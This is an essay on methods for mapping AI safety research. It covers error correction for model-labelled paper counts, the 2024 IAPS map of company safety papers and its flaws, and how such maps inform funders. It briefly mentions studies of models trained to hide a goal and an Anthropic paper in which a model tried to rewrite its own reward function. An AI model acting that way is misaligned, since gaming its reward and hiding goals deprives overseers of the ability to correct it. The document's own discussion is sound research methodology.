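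The model would have misclassified only 16 papers, or 0.7% of the collection, and its κ with the correct labels over all 17 subdomains would be 0.99. Alignment training would lose about 9 of its 457 papers, too few to notice, but the count for model organisms would quadruple.

At most 5 papers can be under model organisms by mistake, because only 5 were coded that way, but the low count doesn't limit how many were missed. The formula doesn't help much when the count is low, and no reweighting can recover the true rate from a count of zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes this extreme case, in which an automatic check on AI agents reported no faults in one dataset.

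Correcting a small count also requires a precise estimate of the false-positive rate. Kim and colleagues used a language model to identify when different reviewers made the same criticism. They tested it on 94 pairs of criticisms that people had judged to be different, and it wrongly matched 3 of them, a false-positive rate of 3.2%. They therefore set the corrected share to zero whenever the observed share was below 3.2%. Because this estimate is based on only 3 errors, the real rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 9%. Applying the same correction to the tracker would reduce 11 of its 17 subdomains to zero.

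Papers on model organisms make up less than 1% of the tracker's safety papers, whether the count is 5 or 21. The map is therefore fairly good evidence that few conference papers are mainly about model organisms, but poor evidence that the topic is rarer than control, whose 9 papers fall between those two counts.

### How a single-label rule creates gaps

A category can also look small even when no coder has made a mistake. Suppose a team trains a language model to hide a goal, then tests whether a new interpretability tool can find it. The team has built a model organism, but the paper's main contribution is the tool. If the codebook allows only one label per paper, every coder should choose interpretability, and the count for model organisms will leave this paper out.

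If 40 papers built model organisms but only 5 were mainly about them, a map that labels each paper only by its main topic would correctly show 5. The coders could agree perfectly, and a check against expert labels would find no errors if the experts followed the same rule. But a funder might conclude from the map that hardly anyone builds model organisms, even though 40 papers did.

*Mapping Scientific Literature with Large Language Models and Topic Modeling* (2025) used a language model to label engineering papers from the journal *PNAS* in two ways. The model gave each of 1,519 abstracts one topic, then gave 18,636 segments of the full texts as many topics as applied. Tissue engineering was often the main topic of an abstract, while bioengineering innovations came up in many segments but were rarely the sole focus of a paper. The labelling rule accounts for only part of this difference,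 because the comparison also switched from abstracts to full texts.

The rule can also hide a trend. If more researchers start building model organisms to test their tools, the practice will spread while the count stays at 5. Asking a separate yes-or-no question for each category would reveal the trend.

### Correcting a count with a gold sample

To measure its error rates, a team needs a gold sample, a subset of papers that experts code with special care. Suppose that the tracker's makers drew 600 of the 11,979 papers from 2026 at random and had experts code them without seeing the model's labels. At eight minutes a paper, this would take about 80 hours. The invented results might look like this:

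| | Experts say safety | Experts say not safety |
|---|---|---|
| Model says safety | 35 | 15 |
| Model says not safety | 5 | 545 |

This table is an error matrix. The model found 35 of the 40 safety papers, a sensitivity of 87.5%, and wrongly labeled 15 of the other 560 as safety papers, a false-positive rate of 2.7%. With these rates, the formula corrects the observed share of safety papers from 8.3% to 6.7%.

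The matrix for a map with many categories has a row and a column for each, and the team solves a set of equations, one per category. This quickly becomes impractical. The tracker's 17 subdomains would need 289 cells, and a random sample of 600 safety papers would include only one or two that the model had labelled as model organisms.

The method assumes that the error rates in the gold sample also apply to the rest of the papers. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used 288 checked items to correct the difference between two conditions in a separate set of 300, where this assumption was in doubt. The corrected difference had an interval from −15 to +20 percentage points. Checking more items would have narrowed the interval but could not have shown that the error rates applied to the separate set. Drawing the gold sample at random from the papers on the map largely avoids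 this problem.

#### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take a more direct route. They measure how far the model's average is from the experts' average in the gold sample, then subtract that difference from the model's average for the whole collection:

$$\hat\theta = \hat p_{\text{all}} - (\hat p_{\text{gold}} - \hat y_{\text{gold}})$$

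Here $\hat p_{\text{all}}$ is the share of papers in the whole collection that the model assigned to the category, while $\hat p_{\text{gold}}$ and $\hat y_{\text{gold}}$ are the shares of the gold sample that the model and the experts assigned to it. In the invented example, the model labelled 50 of the 600 gold-sample papers as safety and the experts labelled 40, so the model's share was 1.67 percentage points higher than the experts'. Subtracting that difference from the model's share across the collection gives a corrected share of 8.34% − 1.67% = 6.67%.

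The method makes no assumption about how accurate the model is. It does assume that the gold papers are a random sample of the same literature and that nobody used them to tune the prompt. A better model makes the result more precise, as the margins of error for the invented example show:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gold sample alone | 6.7% | ±2.0 points |
| Error-rate formula | 6.7% | ±1.8 points |
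| Prediction-powered inference | 6.7% | ±1.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with tuned weighting | 6.7% | ±1.3 points |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the error-rate formula in large samples. The tuned version of this method, from *PPI++* (2023), gives the model's labels less weight when they are less accurate. Without tuning, a poor model can make the confidence interval wider than the gold sample alone would.

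In this example, experts would have to code about 1,000 papers to reach a margin of ±1.5 points without the model's labels. The model therefore saves them from coding about 400 papers, which is helpful but far fewer than the 11,379 they didn't read.

#### Design-based supervised learning

A funder may want to know more than an overall share, such as whether safety papers with company authors have become more common. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed design-based supervised learning for such questions. It works in three steps:

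1. The team uses the gold sample to predict the probability that experts would give each paper the label. In the invented example, experts accepted 35 of the 50 papers that the model labelled as safety, so each such paper gets a prediction of 0.7.
2. For each gold paper, the team adds a correction, which is the expert's label (1 or 0) minus the prediction, divided by the probability of drawing that paper for the gold sample.
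3. The team uses the resulting values in place of labels in its analysis.

If the team drew each paper for expert checking with a probability of 5%, a paper that the model scored 0.7 and experts coded 0 would get 0.7 + (0 − 0.7) / 0.05 = −13.3. This value makes no sense as a label for one paper because each checked paper also represents about 19 papers that nobody checked. Averaged over the collection, the corrections remove the model's bias.

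The team must know each paper's probability of being drawn, and no probability can be zero. The probabilities can differ, which is useful for small categories. A team interested in model organisms could check all 5 papers labelled as such and a large random share of the 777 papers that might include others on the topic, then weight the results to account for the different probabilities.

Egami and colleagues tested the correction method on 17 datasets, using 100 gold labels for each. On a dataset about misinformation, a language model's labels were right 77.6% of the time. Without correction, these labels put the estimated shares off by an average of 9 percentage points, and the 95% intervals contained the true share only 0.6% of the time. Correction removed the bias, and the intervals then contained the true share 96.2% of the time.

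Correction doesn't always make an estimate more accurate. On a dataset about emotions, the model was right only 70.3% of the time, but its mistakes largely cancelled out. The typical error was 2.9 percentage points without correction and 3.2 with it, because correcting from a sample of 100 adds random error. The uncorrected intervals were still misleading, since they contained the true share only 67.2% of the time.

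#### How many papers to check

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests having experts code 5% to 10% of a collection. The 600 expert-coded papers in the example are 5% of the 2026 total, but the margin of error depends mainly on their number, not their percentage. They would be enough to estimate the overall share roughly, but far too few to estimate shares within most subdomains.

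Counts for early years are also hard to verify. For 2019, experts could check all 9 papers labelled as safety papers and 600 of the 2,692 others. Even if they found no safety papers among the 600, about a dozen could remain among the unchecked papers. Including them would more than double the 2019 count, where the trend starts.

Teams can use the same gold sample a little more effectively by keeping the model's probability for each label instead of only its top choice, as *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) recommends. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists free packages that do the calculations, including ppi_py for Python and dsl for R.

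### How the choice of model and prompt changes conclusions

Researchers often skip these corrections and use a model's labels as they are. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often this leads to wrong conclusions. They repeated 37 coding tasks from published social-science studies, using 18 models and at least five prompts per task, and tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another. Testing whether a category has grown is the same kind of comparison, with years as the groups.

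The researchers counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one reached using human labels. The table compares the best model with one of the smallest.

| | Llama 3.2 1B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Found a difference where human labels showed none | 26% | 26% |
| Missed a difference that human labels showed | 59% | 32% |
| Found the opposite difference | 16% | 4% |
| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 50% | 31% |

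The overall risk gives equal weight to cases with and without a real difference. GPT-4o missed far fewer real differences than the small model but reported just as many false ones.

A researcher could usually get a desired result by choosing which model and prompt to use. In 94.4% of cases where human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. Some false positives were likely because there were at least 90 combinations for each hypothesis, but the figure was still 69.7% with only the seven best models. Baumann and colleagues call this "LLM hacking" and stress that honest researchers can do it by accident when they pick one reasonable setup and never try another.

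Agreement among human coders had no significant correlation with the risk of a wrong conclusion. High accuracy reduced this risk but did not eliminate it. On one task, a model scored 96% on a measure of accuracy and still led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time.

These error rates probably overstate the risk for a trend as large as the tracker's. Baumann and colleagues judged conclusions by whether results passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and errors were most common near that threshold. If a result barely passed with human labels and barely failed with a model's labels, they counted it as an error, even though the two estimates might be almost the same. GPT-4o, the best model they tested, is also old by late 2026. But they also removed texts on which human coders disagreed, which made the tasks easier than coding borderline papers.

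Even when GPT-4o correctly found a difference, its estimate of the size was off by an average of 41%, and only 2.7% of its estimates were within 10% of the correct value. A map made with one model may therefore correctly show that a category has grown but be far off about how much.

Baumann and colleagues also tested remedies. Using 100 human labels and none of the model's reduced false discoveries to about 10%. Design-based supervised learning and a related method also reduced them, but missed many more real differences than uncorrected labels did. This is mostly because their intervals reflect the real uncertainty, and a small human-labeled sample can't confirm a small difference. They recommend choosing the models and prompts in advance and reporting the results from all of them. For a map, this could simply mean printing the yearly shares from three or four models side by side.

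### When experts dispute the gold labels

All these corrections replace the model's standard with that of the people who coded the gold sample. If their labels are wrong, the corrected count will be wrong in the same way. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, tested this in simulations where they knew the true labels. A majority vote among coders didn't solve the problem, because the coders tended to make mistakes on the same difficult items.

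In the simulations, the corrected overall share based on majority-vote gold labels was within one percentage point of the truth because the coders' mistakes nearly cancelled out. But the methods that relied on unadjudicated labels underestimated the relationship between the label and another characteristic by 41% to 85%. A trend is this kind of relationship, with year as the other characteristic. The simulated label also applied to about 43% of items, and mistakes are much less likely to cancel out in a category with only 5 papers.

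Chew and Williams propose having an expert adjudicate a random subset of the gold sample, then using those decisions to correct the other human labels. The expert should review mainly items the coders disagreed on, but also some they agreed on. This works if there is a final decision that everyone accepts as correct. They define the true label as whatever the adjudication procedure would produce, so their method can't show that the procedure is right.

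Experts often disagree about what counts as AI safety. Suppose one group counts 40 of the 600 gold papers as safety, while another also includes work on fairness and reliability and counts 60. The corrected share would be about 6.7% by the first standard and 10% by the second. Coding more gold papers would narrow the interval around each figure but wouldn't bring the two closer together. Averaging them would give 8.3%, which neither group would accept.

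The team can instead correct the counts separately for each group and publish both sets. If the share of safety papers rises steeply under both standards, readers can accept the trend without deciding which standard is right. If it rises under only one, the trend depends on the definition, and the team should say so next to the graph.

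## How maps of AI safety research reach funding and research priorities

In September 2024, Delaney, Guest and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, counted the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published on each of 11 topics. They wanted to help governments and philanthropists avoid paying for research that the companies would do anyway. They concluded that three of the topics might progress slowly without outside support (*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, 2024).

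The map covers papers from January 2022 to July 2024, so it is now mainly of historical interest. But the researchers published their data and readers found mistakes in it, which makes it possible to follow the whole process from the search for papers to the resulting advice.

### From 80 papers to three gaps

Delaney and colleagues searched the three companies' websites by hand and used a program to collect papers from the preprint server arXiv that had certain safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They then read titles and abstracts, and sometimes whole papers, and kept the 80 they judged could help developers build AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or enable large-scale misuse.

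The 11 categories came from existing research agendas and conversations with experts. If a paper fitted several categories, the researchers chose the best fit. They also checked their choices with GPT-4o, a language model, and changed some as a result.

| Category | Papers | What the researchers expected companies to do |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | Keep working on it |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Keep working on it |
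| Robustness | 10 | Keep working on it |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Keep working on it |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Do somewhat more |
| Honest AI | 3 | Do somewhat more |
| Safety by design | 2 | Change little (possible gap) |
| Unlearning | 2 | Do somewhat more |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | Change little (possible gap) |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Change little (possible gap) |
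| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | Do somewhat more |

Safety by design means developing new kinds of AI that are safer from the start, such as systems with provable limits on what they will do. Multi-agent safety concerns risks that arise when AI systems interact, such as collusion between pricing programs.

The last column comes from a separate analysis of the companies' incentives. For each category, the researchers asked whether the work would improve a company's reputation, help it deal with regulation or make its products more useful. Seven categories had three papers or fewer, and the researchers used this analysis to decide which of them to count as gaps.

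Control is the most debatable case. It had no papers, and the researchers found little reputational or regulatory reason for companies to pursue it. They left it off the list because they saw nothing to stop companies from taking it up once outsiders had shown its promise. They did see an obstacle for model organisms, since a company that demonstrates deception in its own models might invite regulation or legal liability. The distinction is reasonable, but another team could easily have listed control as a fourth gap. The forecast that companies would take up control has some support. A few months later, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) reported in *Expert Survey* that Google DeepMind had endorsed work on it.

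### A coding error and a missing half

The first published version of IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* was missing nearly a quarter of the papers because of a fault in the researchers' code. The corrected version, finished on 25 September 2024, has 80 papers and two empty categories. The original summary, which lists 61 papers and three empty categories, remained on the web page after the correction.

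The same three gaps appear in both versions. The conclusion may have been robust, or it may have depended more on the incentives analysis than on the counts. The corrected text still gives Anthropic's share of interpretability papers as 12 of 17, although the new total is 19.

A month later, Stein-Perlman (2024) shared the map in a post on the forum LessWrong, *IAPS*. Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, estimated that the data missed about half of the company's interpretability output. He listed three papers and two blog posts that were missing, plus two more papers that would count if the researchers defined interpretability as broadly as they had defined human feedback.

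Delaney replied that both searches had missed most of these papers because DeepMind's website didn't link to them and their titles contained none of the search terms. The team decided not to add them, because correcting the data for only one company would make the comparison with the other two unfair. That is a reasonable objection to adding papers one at a time, but it would not have ruled out a wider search of all three companies.

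Anthropic's website listed its short research updates as papers, so the map included them, but it didn't include DeepMind blog posts that Conmy considered comparable. Delaney preferred to let each company decide what to call a paper. As a result, the comparison between companies partly reflects how they label their publications.

Conmy also questioned two labels, which were GPT-4o's suggestions rather than the final labels. GPT-4o had assigned the interpretability label to a paper on how to identify agents, and the researchers changed it to safety by design. This change doubled that category from one paper to two. Delaney described people reviewing the model's labels, but in the published account the model checked people's labels. This small difference affects how independent the final labels were.

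Adding all five missing papers would raise interpretability's count from 19 to 24 and leave its rank unchanged. The same rate of omission would affect the smallest categories far more. If a search has a 50% chance of finding each paper, a topic with three papers has a one-in-eight chance of appearing to have none.

### What newer maps do

Later maps cover more papers and rely more on software to read them. In *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moore and colleagues found 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities. Including universities helps show whether others are working on topics that companies neglect. But Strauss and colleagues took their Anthropic and OpenAI website papers from the 2024 map, so any omissions in that map could carry over into their own.

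*How much of AI labs research is safety* returns to the original three companies and uses a Gemini model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the work is about safety. Titles are quick to process but less informative than the abstracts used for the conference tracker. An invented paper titled *Refusal Tracing*, for example, could be about safety, customer service or medical consent. The method also rounds each probability to a yes or no, so a title rated 51% likely to be about safety counts as much as one rated 99%. The periods covered differ too, with OpenAI's publications going back to 2016 and DeepMind's only to 2023.

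### How a map can mislead a funder

#### Mistaking few papers for neglect

The 2024 map is good evidence that a low count can mislead, because two of its three possible gaps were already receiving attention. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that their count of zero for multi-agent safety understates what companies were doing. DeepMind had a team for game theory and multi-agent research, and had published *Melting Pot*, a set of tests for cooperation between AI systems. The search missed the second version of *Melting Pot* partly because its title contained none of the search terms.

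Companies had published only two papers on safety by design, but the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency had put £59 million into one branch of it. Delaney and colleagues mention this in a footnote and expect that branch to receive plenty of attention whatever the companies do, but a funder who read only the summary table would miss the investment.

The single-label rule may have affected the third gap. Delaney and colleagues discuss an Anthropic paper in which a model tried to rewrite its own reward function. They place it under power-seeking but note that it overlaps with model organisms. If that paper is among the 80, allowing two labels would have raised the count for model organisms from one to two.

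A high paper count can also mislead. The map did not list safety evaluations as a gap because companies had published nine papers on them and had strong reasons to publish more. But Delaney and colleagues argue that outsiders should fund this work no matter how much of it companies do, because a company has an incentive to design tests that its own models will pass.

#### Counting papers instead of value

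Counting papers gives the same weight to a paper that changes how companies train their models as to one that nobody uses. Stein-Perlman calls the method crude for this reason, but notes that it was the best available way to compare companies' safety publications. In the discussion of the map, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt rejected paper counts and judged, based on informed opinion rather than measurement, that research outside the companies had probably contributed more to safety overall.

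The same discussion shows how easily readers can conclude more than a map supports. One commenter took the small number of papers as strong evidence that most safety research happens outside the leading companies, but the map covered only those companies. The conclusion may be right, but it relied on the commenter's guess about how many papers everyone else had written.

Asking experts about the value of research areas gives a different picture from counting papers. O'Brien and colleagues, working partly at the same institute, asked specialists to rate the importance and tractability of 105 research areas from 1 to 5. Importance meant how much solving an area's main problems would reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Tractability meant whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. The researchers multiplied each area's two average ratings to get its "promise"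 score.

Six of the ten most promising areas involved better evaluations of dangerous capabilities, which the company map had not listed as a gap. Multi-agent safety did well on both approaches, and all of its subareas ranked in the top 30. Control of untrusted models ranked 15th, although it was not on the 2024 list of gaps. The two projects asked different questions, so these differences don't prove the map wrong, but a funder using only one of the projects would have ended up with a different shortlist.

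Only 53 of the 515 people invited took part in the ratings, and most areas had only a handful of raters. The top area, on forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow, got its perfect score for importance from three people. One more rating of 3 would have dropped it to joint fourth place. O'Brien and colleagues recruited many participants who had written leading papers in each area and asked participants to rate the areas they knew best, which may favour areas whose specialists are enthusiastic about them. The team describes the results as directional.

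#### Fixing the categories

If a funder builds a call for proposals around a map's categories, researchers have a reason to describe their projects in those terms, and more papers will fit the categories when the field is next mapped. Work that falls between categories may be harder to fund or even to notice.

The claim that these maps influence funding and research priorities rests mostly on argument, although parts of the process are visible. Delaney and colleagues based their 11 categories on seven main sources, including one by Open Philanthropy, then the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. In 2025, Open Philanthropy issued a $40 million call for proposals divided into 21 research areas. So a funder has influenced a map's categories, and funders do organise calls by category, but it remains to be shown that a map's categories caused researchers to propose different work.

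A funder can limit the danger by leaving part of a call open to projects that fit none of its headings. O'Brien and colleagues similarly asked participants in their survey which areas were missing.

#### Rewarding new labels

If a funder announces that multi-agent safety is neglected, a group that has studied game theory for years could add the word "safety" to its titles and abstracts without changing its research. The next map would then show growth in the field, and the funder might think its programme had worked.

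A suitable word in the title would have brought the second version of *Melting Pot* into the search, so a change of wording could change a count. This is evidence that the method is vulnerable, but it doesn't show how often researchers relabel their work for money. Relabelling can also be honest. If the game theorists start testing their ideas on AI agents, "safety" may describe their work more accurately than the old label. A coder would have to compare the group's methods and questions before and after the announcement to tell honest relabelling from relabelling for money.

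#### Leaving out unpublished work

Like the larger maps, the 2024 map leaves out research that companies keep private. Delaney and colleagues expect this to affect robustness in particular, since attackers can learn what to avoid from a paper on how to block attacks. Interpretability research is easier to publish, and good papers help companies recruit researchers. The gap between the two in the table, 19 papers to 10, could therefore partly reflect what companies are willing to release.

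The researchers tried to account for private work by analysing companies' incentives, but a plausible reason for keeping work private doesn't show how much of it exists. A funder considering a large programme could ask the companies directly, perhaps in confidence.

### How the field sets priorities in practice

Some of the most prominent statements of priorities come from discussion among experts. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The writers started from the 2025 edition, added research proposals from the International AI Safety Report and other recent frameworks, and revised the draft over several rounds of comments from a steering committee and conference participants, and they don't describe counting papers at any stage.

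The new edition stresses misuse, openly released models and AI that resists oversight because incidents and capabilities had grown in those areas. It also adds societal resilience (society's ability to withstand failures and misuse) as a fourth main heading, alongside risk assessment, development and control. A coder still using the three headings from 2025 would not have counted work on resilience separately.

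The section on child safety describes the science as comparatively mature and identifies the main needs as common standards, adoption and safeguards that users can't easily remove. A paper count wouldn't show this. Even if a map showed few papers on the subject, funding additional general research might do less good than helping companies use existing tools.

A consensus process can pass over an idea that only a few specialists understand, and its participants have an interest in seeing their own fields on the list. The resulting list also tends to be broad. O'Brien and colleagues noted that the 2025 edition, like other overviews of the time, didn't rank research directions against one another. A funder with money for two projects would still have to choose among dozens of priorities.

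Ranking risks is another option. *New paper prioritizing risks from AI* describes a study in which 272 experts compared 24 areas of risk over several rounds. The results can help a funder see what experts worry about, but research may do little to reduce a serious risk, or the risk may need regulation more than papers.

#### A map made by hand each year

The Shallow Review of technical AI safety, by the consultancy Arb Research, is closer to a coded map. Its 2025 edition received funding from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The reviewers collected about 3,300 links to papers, posts and organisations and sorted around 800 of them into about 70 research agendas. Work can appear under several agendas, which avoids the single-label problem of the 2024 company map.

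According to Shallow Review's *Methodology*, the team used language models to filter the links and suggest categories. They found that the models systematically left things out, so they classified the remaining links again by hand. They also used a model to revise the list of agendas to fit the papers, but were unhappy with the results. The team asked fifty researchers to check the parts they knew.

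The team warns that the omission of a paper or researcher is not strong evidence of irrelevance. Before moving most of the apparently inactive agendas to a separate list, the team asked people involved whether it had missed any work. This precaution takes little effort and would help with any suspected gap, because a specialist can often name the missing papers in a few minutes, as Conmy did.

Comparing one year's review with the next is harder. The number of links rose from about 300 in 2024 to about 800 in 2025, but the team estimates that the field grows by about 20% a year. That growth would have added about 60 links, so most of the increase probably came from a more thorough search. The team also split and merged agendas, and replaced its main division between "control" and "understanding" with one between methods that look inside a model and methods that don't. A funder could use the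 review to find people and projects, but changes from one year to the next may not reflect trends in the field.

#### A map used to argue for a broader field

In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh coded research papers to challenge the idea that AI safety is mainly about existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research, followed citations from 11 influential papers, and chose 383 papers from 2,783 candidates. They read the chosen papers in full, added keywords, and grouped the papers by the risks they addressed.

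The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data. The smallest group, which included the papers on existential risk, dealt with undesirable behaviour. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the long tradition of making technology safe, and they propose a broader definition of the field. They add that involving more people could bring more funding.

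The search made this result more likely. To be found through the databases, a paper had to contain a term for AI and a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". Statisticians commonly use "robust" to describe methods that cope with noise and outliers, so a search for it will find many papers about those methods. The review also excluded posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss existential risk at length, and it covered preprints only through citations. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge the missing sources.

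Their argument doesn't need exact percentages, however, because a substantial body of other safety research is enough to refute the claim that AI safety is only about existential risk. Few readers would dispute that this research exists after seeing the list. The review gives much weaker support to any claim about what share of the whole field works on each risk, especially because its search ended in November 2023.

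Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also accept that adding their own keywords introduced some bias, but expect its effect to be minimal because they coded so many papers. Coding more papers doesn't correct a consistent bias, so a test with an independent coder would have been better evidence that the effect is minimal.

When a funder reserves money for AI safety, its definition of the field affects who can apply. Researchers working on noisy data can apply under the broader definition, but most of them can't under the definition in *Whose Safety?*. A map can show how much work each definition includes, but the funder still has to decide which problems the money is for.

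### What health research adds

Medical funders classify their grants as well as the resulting papers, so they can see how much money goes to a subject. In 2006, the US Congress required the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research, to report its spending by category. The NIH introduced its current system in 2008 to make these reports more consistent and transparent. *How much are we spending?*, a study of Canadian spending on heart disease, explains that the system matches words and phrases in the full text of grant applications to definitions shared across the NIH.

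*An analysis of the Clinical and Translational Science Award pilot project portfolio* describes a vocabulary of 407 categories that specialists review every year, adding new ones and updating the rest. A small team mapping AI safety could hardly do that much work, but the example shows that a funder can keep a classification stable enough for annual reports while still letting it change.

A general system doesn't answer every question. *Assessment of Prevention Research Measuring Leading Risk Factors and Causes of Mortality* introduced a separate taxonomy to measure how much the NIH spent on preventing disease. Researchers used machine learning to pick out likely prevention projects from 64,744 new awards and subprojects, and people then coded a sample by hand. In the Canadian study, whose researchers couldn't see full applications, two people independently screened grant titles.

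The UK's Health Research Classification System records both the health problem a grant addresses and the kind of research activity, such as prevention or treatment. The 2024 company map combined both kinds of information in one list, which included multi-agent safety, a problem, and mechanistic interpretability, a way of studying many problems. A paper that used interpretability to study interacting agents could count under only one of these categories. Coding the problem and the activity separately would have recorded both.

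To apply this approach to AI safety, researchers would code grants, including those that have not yet produced papers. The resulting map would have included the £59 million in funding for safety by design. It would still miss most of what companies spend on their own staff. The Shallow Review no longer collects public funding figures.

The NIH system is evidence that classification can support regular public accounts of spending. To find out whether it also leads to better spending, researchers would have to compare decisions made with and without the categories, then follow the research for years.

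### Signs that funders act on maps

Many people who map AI safety research want funders to use their maps. The Singapore contributors hope to inform research funding, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend specific investments, including independent evaluations and test environments for interacting agents. These are statements of intent, and a later grant in the same area would not show that the advice led to it.

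The timing of known funding illustrates the difficulty. The £59 million for safety by design was already in place when Delaney and colleagues published their map, and Open Philanthropy's $40 million call closed in April 2025, a month before the expert survey came out. If the map and survey had come out first, a reader might have credited them with funding decisions they did not influence.

Funding for the Shallow Review is better evidence of interest, because a funder evidently thought an overview was worth paying for, but it doesn't show whether the overview changed any grants. Influence may also be informal. Jaan Tallinn, who has funded AI research, contributed to the 2026 Singapore document, and people who take part in such discussions can take ideas back to their organisations without citing a report.

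Better evidence would be a written explanation of a decision in which the funder named the map and said what it would otherwise have done. Funders could easily provide this, for example in a paragraph accompanying each new programme.

### The case for using maps anyway

Funders have to choose which research to support whether or not they have a map of the field. O'Brien and colleagues worry that, without guidance on priorities, money will flow to the best-known laboratories and the dominant approaches. Even a flawed count of papers can lead a funder to look at subjects that its own contacts never mention. Asking a few contacts in the field also involves sampling and classification, but with fewer people and no published rules.

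A large difference between research areas can hold even if the map contains many errors. The companies published 31 papers on human feedback and none that the map assigned to multi-agent safety. If the search had missed ten papers on multi-agent safety and none on human feedback, the ratio would still be about three to one. Readers can safely conclude that these companies published more on human feedback during that period. To decide that multi-agent safety needs funding, they would need further evidence about what others are doing, whether the work is promising and who could do it.

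Delaney and colleagues wrote that their map could not identify promising funding opportunities on its own. They listed questions it left out, including whether a line of research might do harm and which institutions were best placed to fund it, and they planned to address such questions in later work.

Unlike most private advice, the map was also open to correction. Its makers disclosed the coding error, kept the original version available and released their data, which let Conmy find the missing papers within hours or days of the forum post. The correction didn't reach the old summary on the IAPS website, and the missing papers stayed out of the count. But a funder who read the exchange would have known which figures to doubt and whom to ask about them.
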